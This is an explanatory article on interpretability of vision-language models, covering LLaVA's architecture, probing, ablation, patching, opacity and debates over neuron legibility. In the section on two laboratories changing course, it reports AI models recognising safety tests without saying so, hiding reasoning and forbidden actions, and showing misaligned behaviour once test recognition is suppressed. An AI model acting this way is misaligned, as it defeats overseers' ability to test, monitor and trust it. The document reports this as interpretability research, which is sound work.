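# Looking inside vision-language models: what probing, ablation, patching and weight editing can explain

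## How a vision-language model turns an image into words

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text. Depending on the input text, it may answer a question about a photograph, write a caption or copy out the words on a road sign. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides modern VLMs into a visual encoder that turns the image into vectors, a language model that processes and generates text, and a mechanism that gives the language model access to the image vectors.

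The developers of many VLMs publish every number in them, so anyone can run, inspect and change these models. But the numbers alone do not show why a model gave a particular answer. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain such answers by working out what the network computes. Researchers often record some of the numbers inside a running model, or delete, exchange or overwrite them and check what happens to the answer. Interpreting the results requires some knowledge of the model's parts.

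LLaVA-1.5 is a convenient model for learning the parts because its design is simple and many interpretability researchers have used it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, built it by using a small network to connect an existing image encoder, CLIP, to an existing language model, Vicuna. One of their test pictures shows a man ironing clothes on the back of a yellow SUV in city traffic. They asked, "What is the color of the shirt that the man is wearing?", and told the model to reply with a single word or phrase. It answered "Yellow".

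### From pixels to visual tokens

*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes the path of an image through LLaVA-1.5. Software first crops the image to a square and resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels. It then divides the square into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches. Each patch is 14 by 14 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, for a total of 588 numbers.

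The image encoder turns each patch into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The version of CLIP in LLaVA-1.5 has 24 layers and works with vectors of 1,024 numbers, according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP. CLIP's developers trained an image network and a text network together so that a picture and its caption would have similar vectors. LLaVA-1.5 uses only the image network.

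Inside the encoder, every patch can exchange information with every other patch, so the vector for a patch of the man's sleeve may also carry information about the car or the street. Each vector still has a place in the grid, but the design doesn't guarantee that it describes only that place.

The encoder's output is a table of 576 rows and 1,024 columns. The language model in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 works with vectors of 4,096 numbers, so something has to convert one format into the other. This is the job of the projector. In the first LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) presented in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, the projector was a single matrix W:

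H = W · Z

Here Z is the encoder's output and H is the set of converted vectors. LLaVA-1.5 replaces the matrix with a two-layer network, which can also apply a non-linear transformation. The number of vectors stays at 576. The converted vectors are called visual tokens.

Software splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one in a fixed table called the embedding matrix. The model then joins the visual and text tokens into one sequence. If the text has M tokens, the sequence has 576 + M positions, each holding a vector of 4,096 numbers.

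From this point on, the language model applies the same operations to text and visual tokens. A text token always starts as a row of the embedding matrix, but a visual token can be any vector the projector produces, and it may not be close to any word's vector. Researchers call this kind of input a soft prompt.

LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, can produce more visual tokens because it encodes up to five views of an image separately. *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) gives its maximum as 2,880.

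### Inside the language backbone

The language model inside a VLM is called its language backbone. According to Neo and colleagues, it holds more than 95% of the parameters in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and most of the experiments on LLaVA concern this part. The backbone is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. It has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each (*Not All Attention Heads Contribute to Critical Visual Token Selection*, 2026), for a total of 1,024 heads.

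At each token position the backbone keeps a running vector. It starts as the visual token or text token at that position, and every layer adds something to it. For one position, layer l performs this update:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

The vector h(l−1) is what the position held before the layer, a(l) is the combined output of the layer's attention heads, and f(l) is the output of its MLP (short for multilayer perceptron; many papers call it the feed-forward network). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. Writing out the update for all 32 layers shows why the name is useful:

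h(32) = h(0) + a(1) + f(1) + a(2) + f(2) + … + a(32) + f(32)

The final vector is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added, so an experimenter can remove one contribution without changing the rest of the formula. The values of the later terms will still change, because each layer computes its output from the current stream. Removing a(5), for example, changes the input to f(5) and to all the layers after it.

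Attention heads move information between positions. Without them, the word "shirt" could not affect what the model computes at the end of the question, and no part of the picture could affect any word. A head works in three steps.

1. It computes a query vector for the receiving position and a key vector for each position it may draw on. The dot product of query and key, divided by a constant, gives a score for each pair.
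2. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive fractions that add up to 1. These fractions are the head's attention pattern.
3. The head computes a value vector for each source position, averages the value vectors using the fractions, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the residual stream at the receiving position.

Suppose that at the last position of the question, an attention head puts 0.7 of its attention on the visual tokens that cover the shirt. Most of what the head adds at that position then comes from those tokens. Its value and output matrices determine what it copies from them, and Elhage and colleagues stress that this is separable from which tokens it attends to. A researcher can therefore block or redirect a head's attention without changing those matrices.

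Each position in the backbone can draw only on itself and earlier positions. In the sequence that Neo and colleagues describe, the visual tokens come before the question, so the question cannot influence them. The backbone would compute the same thing at the position of the man's sleeve if the user had asked about the traffic instead. It can combine information from the image and the question only from the question's positions onwards.

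The MLP works on each position separately, so it can transform what the heads have brought in but cannot bring in information from other positions itself. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to 4,096 numbers. If a head has copied information about a famous building to some position, an MLP could in principle add the name of the city. Whether MLPs do store facts this way has to be tested by experiment.

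### From the last vector to a word

After the last layer, the model takes the residual stream at the final position and multiplies it by another table, the unembedding matrix. This gives one score for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ exp(z_v)

Here z_w is the logit of token w, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the vocabulary held only "Yellow", "Orange" and "White", with logits of 6, 4 and 3, their probabilities would be about 84%, 11% and 4%. Adding 10 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Many experiments therefore measure the gap between the logits of two candidate answers, which can reveal a shift too small to change the word the model prints.

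Liu and colleagues evaluated LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. The model appends that token to the sequence and repeats the calculation to get the next one, until it produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the image, the question and the part of the answer already written.

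The same product was the training objective. The original LLaVA's developers first adjusted only the projector, so that the existing backbone would give high probability to the captions of about 595,000 images. They then adjusted the projector and the backbone together on conversations, descriptions and reasoning questions about images. They left CLIP unchanged throughout. The objective doesn't specify how the backbone should represent a shirt or which head should handle colour. Any such arrangement arose because it helped predict the next token, or because Vicuna already had it from its training on text.

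### Other routes for the image

*Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Basu, Grayson and colleagues, 2024) sorts VLMs into two families. One, which includes LLaVA, places visual tokens in the backbone's input sequence. The other keeps the image outside that sequence and feeds it in through extra layers.

BLIP, an earlier and smaller model from Salesforce, takes this outside route. Each block of its text network has a cross-attention layer between the ordinary attention layer and the MLP (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022). In cross-attention, the queries come from the text positions, while the keys and values come from the image encoder. To answer a question, BLIP runs the question through a text encoder with these layers, then passes the resulting vectors to a separate decoder that writes the answer.

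In BLIP, a known set of layers carries the image into the text, so a researcher can study or disable those layers directly. LLaVA-1.5 has no such set. The same heads that connect "shirt" to "man" can also connect "shirt" to a patch of the picture, and researchers have to find out which heads do so.

Like LLaVA, InstructBLIP gives its language backbone a sequence of image vectors, but it produces them with a Q-Former, a small transformer between the image encoder and the backbone (Dai, Li and colleagues, *InstructBLIP*, 2023). The Q-Former starts from a fixed set of learned vectors, called queries, which collect information from the encoder's output by cross-attention. *BLIP-2* (2023), the model InstructBLIP builds on, uses 32 queries. InstructBLIP's Q-Former also receives the text of the question, so the same photograph can yield different image vectors for different questions. None of these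 vectors corresponds to a fixed square of the picture, so deleting "the tokens where the shirt is", an experiment that makes sense in LLaVA-1.5, has no direct equivalent in InstructBLIP.

Qwen3-VL-8B is a much more recent model from Alibaba's Qwen team. Like LLaVA, it has an encoder, a connecting network and a language backbone. The backbone has 36 layers of 32 heads, or 1,152 heads in all, and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. The connecting network merges each two-by-two block of encoder vectors into one visual token. Because the encoder accepts images of varying size, the number of visual tokens depends on the image. After an initial stage, the developers trained all three parts together, whereas LLaVA's encoder never changed during training.

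Qwen3-VL also departs from the simple picture by taking extra features from three levels of the image encoder and adding them to the residual stream in the first three layers of the backbone, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The update for a visual position in those layers therefore has an additional term. The developers call this mechanism DeepStack, after an earlier model that used the later entries to bring in close-up crops of the image. In Qwen3-VL, as *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out, the added features cover the same grid with the same number of tokens and differ in the depth of the encoder they come from. Blanking out the visual tokens at the input of Qwen3-VL does not fully remove the image, because the first three layers add more image features.

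### Weights, activations and five kinds of experiment

All these models contain two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights are fixed by training and make up the embedding matrix, the projector, and the matrices in each head and MLP. LLaVA-1.5-7B has about seven billion of them, and they are the same for every image and question. Activations are the numbers the model computes from the weights anew for each input. They include the visual tokens, the residual stream, the outputs of the heads and the logits. For a sequence of 600 positions, the residual stream alone comes to nearly 80 million numbers over 32 layers.

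The fractions in an attention pattern are activations because they depend on the input, although many papers call them "attention weights". A head's weights are its query, key, value and output matrices.

A change to an activation lasts for one run, while a change to a weight stays until someone reverses it. In *Gaze Heads* (2026), for example, Gandikota and Bau add a bias to the attention scores of chosen heads while Qwen3-VL-8B is generating an answer, raising the scores for one part of the picture and lowering them for the rest. This doesn't change the weights, so the model is the same as before once they stop applying the bias. Basu and colleagues make both kinds of change in one paper. They copy activations from one run of LLaVA into another, and they also calculate new values for a matrix in an early MLP and store them. The model then uses the new matrix in every later run, including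 runs on images and questions unrelated to the edit.

The review *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models* groups the field's methods by technique. The methods also fall into five kinds, based on what the researcher does to the model.

| Kind | What the researcher does | Question it asks | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Records activations and decodes them, for instance with a probe (a small classifier trained on them) or the logit lens (the unembedding matrix applied to an earlier layer) | What information can be recovered at this point? | No change |
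| Remove | Replaces a part's output with zero, an average or noise (ablation), or blocks attention between chosen positions (attention knockout) | Does the answer depend on this part or connection? | One run |
| Swap | Copies an activation from one run into another (activation patching) | Does this activation carry the difference between the two answers? | One run |
| Redirect | Pushes activations or attention in a chosen direction (steering) | Can a change here control the output? | One run |
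| Rewrite | Changes stored weights (weight editing) | Can a stored change alter one behaviour and leave the others intact? | Every later run |

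## What it means to call a model opaque when every weight can be read

An open model such as LLaVA-1.5-7B is opaque in the sense that someone can inspect every part of it and still be unable to explain its behaviour, such as why it answers "Yellow" to the question about the man's shirt. People also call AI systems opaque for simpler reasons, such as a company's refusal to publish them, and these kinds of opacity need different remedies.

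### Kinds of opacity

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) describes three sources of opacity: secrecy, lack of expertise, and a mismatch between how machine-learning systems compute and how people reason.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their flagship models secret, so outside researchers cannot record or change anything inside them. Other models are only partly secret. LLaVA's developers released its weights, code and training data, but OpenAI never released the 400 million pairs of images and texts on which it trained CLIP, LLaVA's image encoder. Researchers therefore cannot count, for example, how many of those images show yellow cars.

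Opacity that comes from a lack of expertise depends on the reader. Someone who has never programmed cannot follow the code that runs LLaVA, but a course in machine learning would largely fix that.

The mismatch remains even when an expert has full access to the model. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a measure of error, and it does not favour steps that a person would recognise. Burrell's example was a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person might describe the task as looking for a closed loop or a horizontal bar, but the network's internal units did not correspond to those shapes. LLaVA has the same problem at a far larger scale.

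The philosopher Paul Humphreys had already given a more general definition in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the steps someone must know to understand how the result came about. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes that knowledge impossible.

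Whether LLaVA is essentially opaque depends on which elements are relevant. The backbone uses each of its weights about once per token, for one multiplication and one addition, so a 600-token sequence takes more than eight trillion operations. Checking one per second would take a person over 250,000 years. If every operation is relevant, no human can know them all. But if only the roles of a few dozen components matter, LLaVA is opaque only until someone works those roles out.

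Mario Krenn, who studies AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to find solutions that physicists can no longer understand, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). He also thinks new tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. To teach people what a network has learned, Been Kim of Google DeepMind had chess grandmasters solve puzzles built around concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. The grandmasters' scores improved, and their comments suggested they had grasped some of the ideas, though it was hard to judge how completely. Learning can apparently reduce some of the mismatch between what a network has learned and what people understand.

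In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), Kathleen Creel distinguished three things a person can know about a computer system. The first is the algorithm, meaning the general procedure the system follows. The second is the structure, meaning how the code carries out that procedure. The third is a particular run, meaning what happened when the program processed certain data on a certain machine.

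A researcher with an open VLM can save every activation from its run on the ironing picture, and the published code shows how the layers fit together. But the same code would also run with random weights and produce gibberish. The procedure LLaVA uses to find a shirt and name its colour is in the trained weights, and nobody wrote it down. Publishing a model therefore gives users a lot of information about its structure and runs but very little about its algorithm.

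### From access to explanation

The case for calling an open model opaque rests on three premises and a conclusion.

1. All the model's parameters are available, and so is every activation for any input.
2. Explaining a behaviour requires parts whose roles someone can state, so that the behaviour follows from what the parts do.
3. The available parts of a VLM have no such roles.
4. Therefore, access to the parameters does not explain the behaviour.

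LLaVA's parameters are available, but it is less clear that an explanation of the model must identify parts with roles, because some explanations do not. In the ironing picture, a researcher could repaint the SUV blue and ask about the shirt again. If the answer changed to "Blue", the colour of the car would explain it without reference to any layer or head. That may be all a user needs, but it would not explain how the model mixed up the two objects or show in which other pictures it would do so. To answer those questions, researchers usually want a mechanism, which has to be described in terms of its parts.

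The most contested of the three claims is that the available parts have no roles that anyone could state. If it is false, access to the weights still doesn't explain the model, because someone has to discover the roles first. But the model would then be opaque only because that work is unfinished.

### A test on a chip that engineers understand

Failing to find roles is weak evidence that there are none. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by applying standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and an early Atari games console. Engineers understand this chip completely. Its transistors form logic gates, the gates form larger units such as adders and registers, and these units carry out the program's instructions.

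Jonas and Kording ran a simulation of the chip as it started up three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation gave them the state of every transistor at every moment, much as a researcher can record every activation in LLaVA. They then removed each of the 3,510 transistors, one at a time. Removing any one of 1,565 made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 affected some games but not others.

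Some of the chip's transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that Donkey Kong happened to need and another game did not. Someone who knew nothing about the chip might wrongly conclude that these transistors are specific to Donkey Kong.

Other methods had similar limitations. The activity of some transistors tracked the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel, even though they had no special role in setting it. A technique that compresses many recordings into a few patterns picked up signals related to the chip's clock and memory access but did not show how the chip processes information. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found real structure in the data but did not recover the hierarchy of gates, adders and registers.

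In this experiment the researchers had full access to a system whose parts have roles, and their methods still missed most of those roles. A researcher who cannot say what a neuron in LLaVA is for may be in the same position. The comparison is limited, though, because engineers designed the 6502 in levels so that they could build and repair it, while training doesn't require a neural network to have such levels. VLM researchers can also try thousands of pictures and questions, whereas Jonas and Kording had three games.

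The opposite error is to find an explanation where there is nothing to explain. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that several popular methods, including probes and even some causal analyses, can produce plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights, which have not learned anything. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons it made. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against specific alternatives.

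### Understanding the model and understanding the world

A different reply to the argument is that people often do not need to know the mechanism. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that when scientists try to understand the world with a complex model, the obstacle is often "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to be about. She thinks the model's complexity matters much less.

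Sullivan compares networks that classify skin lesions with a network that guessed people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Their inner workings are equally hard to follow. But doctors have long studied how a lesion's appearance relates to disease, so the skin classifiers can add to existing knowledge. The face network had no comparable evidence behind it for a link between facial structure and orientation, and it may have relied on how people groomed themselves or posed.

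Suppose an ecologist uses a VLM to sort photographs from a wildlife camera. On Sullivan's account, the ecologist mainly needs evidence that the model's labels match the animals, and a map of the model's attention heads would add little to that evidence. The ecologist can get it by checking a sample in the field.

Sullivan's reply shows that a scientist can learn from a model without a full account of its insides. It does not help someone who wants to understand the model itself, such as why LLaVA output "Yellow". In practice, understanding the model can also help the scientist who is using it to learn about something else. Field checks cover only the conditions in which someone made them, so a label that depended on snow in the background would pass every check in winter. An ecologist who knew what the model relies on could spot the problem before spring.

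### Neurons with several jobs

The claim that a network's parts lack statable roles comes mostly from research on neurons. A neuron is one entry in the longer vector that an MLP computes between its input and output matrices. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, each of the 32 MLPs has 11,008 neurons. Neuron i has an activation a_i, which depends on the input, and an output vector w_i, which is fixed. The MLP adds the following sum to the residual stream:

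f = a_1·w_1 + a_2·w_2 + … + a_n·w_n

Researchers have found many polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example is in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014. The neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such neurons make it harder to explain a model by listing the active neurons and what each contributed, which would be possible if each neuron stood for one thing, such as "yellow" or "sleeve".

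A neuron that responds to very different inputs may still serve a single function. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), by Gabriel Goh and colleagues, reports such neurons in CLIP. One responded to photographs of spiders, images of the word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man, which have the same subject even though they share almost no pixels. The researchers compared it to a neuron in a human patient's brain that had responded both to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

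Goh and colleagues also exploited this overlap between words and pictures. When they stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Their catalogue describes neurons in a convolutional version of CLIP, an older type of image network. LLaVA uses a transformer version, so the catalogue is not a guide to individual neurons in LLaVA's encoder.

The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature here is a property of the input, such as the presence of a car. Suppose that feature j has strength s_j and that the network represents it as a direction d_j, a vector of length 1 in the space of neuron activations. The full activation vector is then

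x = s_1·d_1 + s_2·d_2 + s_3·d_3 + …

To read off the strength of feature i, a later part of the network can take the dot product of x with d_i:

x · d_i = s_i + Σ s_j (d_j · d_i), summed over all j other than i

The sum at the end is interference from the other features. With 11,008 neurons, up to 11,008 features can have directions at right angles to one another, which gives zero interference. Any further features have to overlap with some of the others. But in a space that large, the dot product of two random directions typically has a magnitude of only about 0.01. If few features are present at any one time, the total interference stays small, so the network can hold many more features than it has neurons.

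A single neuron takes part in many features, which may be unrelated, so it is hard to tell from its activation which of them is present. Many researchers responded by training sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break the activations into separate features, and they study those features instead of the neurons.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove that there is superposition, however. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways they could arise. In the simplest, the features are at right angles to one another but don't line up with the neurons. With two neurons and two features, for example, the first feature might raise both neurons equally, while the second raises one and lowers the other. Each neuron then responds to both features, even though there are no more features than neurons, and rotating the axes would separate the features perfectly. A network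 could also encode features in a non-linear way, or build a representation that does not break down into features at all, in which case a longer list of features would not help.

### The case that neurons are already legible

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers who found the multimodal neurons in CLIP, proposed as a working hypothesis that the field had misread its early evidence. The essay holds that a person can state what most neurons do, and that researchers can study them directly without untangling the network first. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an AI startup that does interpretability research.

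Part of the evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. When researchers first studied this network, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. The model size and training data stayed the same, but 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks stood for broader categories, such as cars in general where a larger network had neurons for many kinds of car. Superposition would instead predict that smaller networks pack unrelated things into the same neurons.

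Cammarata also withdraws an example that helped introduce superposition. In *Zoom In* (2020), he, Chris Olah and other colleagues described a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car in a combination of neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads the combination. He has also come to think that the neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects a V shape found in both, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim That AI Models May Be Easier* (2026).

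For language models, the essay relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in this model can have positive or negative activations, and Cammarata counts each sign, or "pole", separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI rated about 1.7% of a language model's neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

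Between the 1.7% and 90% results, the models, the tools and the definition of a job all changed. Cammarata says that the exact share depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one accepts as "one thing". He argues that a neuron often adds related meanings during training, which he calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who had watched it develop would probably count one job, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might count two unrelated ones.

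Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, support part of this view by examining what neurons output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of a Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the token "John", for the program John the Ripper in one and the evangelist in the other. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented something related to the fact.

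*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, argues that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. Its main sparsity test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. The researchers kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.9%.

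inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, carried out a related measurement on 23 open models. The study asked how many neurons a model must keep on each token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The figures for Google's Gemma 3 models show both trends.

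| | Smallest Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | Largest Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of neurons needed per token | 37.9% | 21.5% |
| Number of neurons needed per token | about 14,000 | about 286,000 |

This result does not change the 90% estimate, because inneratom-ai did not check what individual neurons do. But even if each of 286,000 neurons had a clear label, an explanation of one token could still be far too long for anyone to follow. Most single answers may need fewer neurons, because the loss limit covers everything the model predicts across a body of text. inneratom-ai credits earlier work by the research organisation Transluce, which showed that small sets of neurons can accurately explain particular behaviours.

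In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents Goodfire's findings rest on, and whether the labels would still predict a neuron's behaviour on gibberish, malicious prompts or patterns that the model has to learn within the prompt. Interpretability is most useful when a model does something unexpected, so labels that work only on familiar text would miss the cases that matter most. The same question arises about images in VLMs. Qwen3-32B takes only text, so the audit of it cannot show whether neurons remain readable at the positions of visual tokens.

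Some researchers reject the essay's conclusion more broadly. Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University regards it as little more than a hunch. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes it. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, quoted by Newsroom America, puts the share of a leading model's internals that anyone understands at under 0.01%. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's do not strictly contradict each other, because a person may be able to say what most neurons do and still understand very little of what they compute together.

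On present evidence, the claim that a network's parts have no roles we can state looks too strong as a general statement about neurons. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that nobody has yet shown how to explain most of what a large model does from the roles of single neurons.

### Two laboratories change course

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic both used to aim for such an account but have since turned to narrower goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that DeepMind's team had given up trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks and would work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI.

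They gave two groups of reasons. Rapid progress in AI had created new problems and opportunities. The field's record also suggested that partial understanding could be useful, while near-complete understanding still seemed far out of reach. Their leading example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests, but it had become good at recognising tests. Researchers did not need a full account of the model to subtract a direction associated with that recognition from its activations. When they did, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases.

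The DeepMind team also thought it had measured its progress badly. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them by how accurately they reproduced a model's activations and how few active features they needed to do so. Better scores did not show whether the method helped anyone understand a model. The team learned more from practical tests, several of which gave disappointing results. It now recommends choosing a concrete task with a measurable outcome and asking in advance whether success would count as progress towards the real goal.

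Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reported Nanda's view that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead". The DeepMind post is more cautious. It does not rule out that full reverse-engineering could work with enough time and investment, or call for everyone to stop trying. A commenter objected to the post's emphasis on foreseeable benefits, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that a demand for results within ten years might have put them off.

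Anthropic's team announced its own change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now puts more effort into research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is turning out to be easier.

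Lindsey's other reasons are about urgency. Developers often look for misbehaviour by reading what a model writes, including its written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. AI systems have also carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the model when it acted. These would be reasons to work on something else first even if a full account were possible.

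One of the translation tools that Anthropic favours comes from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). One language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, but it doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable. The descriptions still became more informative during training, and they helped to reveal cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested but didn't say so. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

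## Reading the internals, and the gap between stored and used information

Finding information inside a model does not show that the model used it to produce an answer. A researcher who reads the colour of the man's shirt from LLaVA's activations could be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

- The colour is decodable. A classifier can predict it from the activation, including for pictures that played no part in building the classifier.
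- The model represents the colour. At a minimum, the activation must vary with the colour itself and not merely with something that tends to accompany it.
- The model uses the colour. Changing what the activation records about it would change the answer.

A toy model with only two numbers in its activation shows how these claims come apart. Suppose that every picture shows a man in front of a car, and that the shirt and the car are each either yellow or white. The activation is h = (h₁, h₂), where h₁ is +1 for a yellow car and −1 for a white one, and h₂ records the colour of the shirt in the same way. When a user asks about the shirt, the output layer computes this gap between two logits:

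z(Yellow) − z(White) = 4·h₁ + 0·h₂

A probe for the shirt's colour computes 0·h₁ + 1·h₂ and predicts yellow if the result is positive.

| Car | Shirt | Activation | Probe's prediction for the shirt | Logit gap | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Yellow | (1, 1) | Yellow | 4 | Yellow |
| Yellow | White | (1, −1) | White | 4 | Yellow |
| White | Yellow | (−1, 1) | Yellow | −4 | White |
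| White | White | (−1, −1) | White | −4 | White |

The probe is right about all four pictures, but the model is right about only two. Multiplying h₂ by a hundred would not change any of the answers. The model represents the colour of the shirt but does not use it to answer this question.

A probe can also decode a property that the model does not represent. Suppose the activation held only h₁, which records the car's colour, and every man in the training pictures wore a shirt that matched his car. A probe could then predict the shirt's colour perfectly from h₁. Testing the probe on pictures where the colours differ would reveal the mistake.

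LLaVA-1.5-7B has far more room for unused information than the toy model. At the last layer, one direction in the 4,096-dimensional residual stream determines whether "Yellow" or "White" gets the higher logit. The activation can vary along the 4,095 directions orthogonal to it without changing which word scores higher. In earlier layers, the output matrix alone is not enough to identify the unused directions, because later layers may still move the information into a direction that affects the output.

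### What a probe's score means

To build a probe, a researcher runs the model on labelled inputs, saves the activations from one layer and trains a classifier on them. A linear probe calculates the probability of each label as

p = softmax(A·h + b)

where the matrix A has one row for each label and b is a vector of constants. Researchers often prefer linear probes because they are too simple to do much computation of their own. A powerful probe might work out the answer itself. The pixels of a photograph already determine the colour of a shirt, for example, and a large enough network could learn to extract it from them, but this would reveal nothing about LLaVA.

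*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Its main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe labels each word in a sentence with one of 45 categories, such as noun or verb. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. These tags followed no rule of grammar, so a probe could predict them only by memorising each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

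They tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large MLP could also learn nearly all the random tags. The MLP's high score on the real tags is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo had organised words by part of speech.

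Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks most important. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have given the probe easier access to each word's identity, which helps with memorisation.

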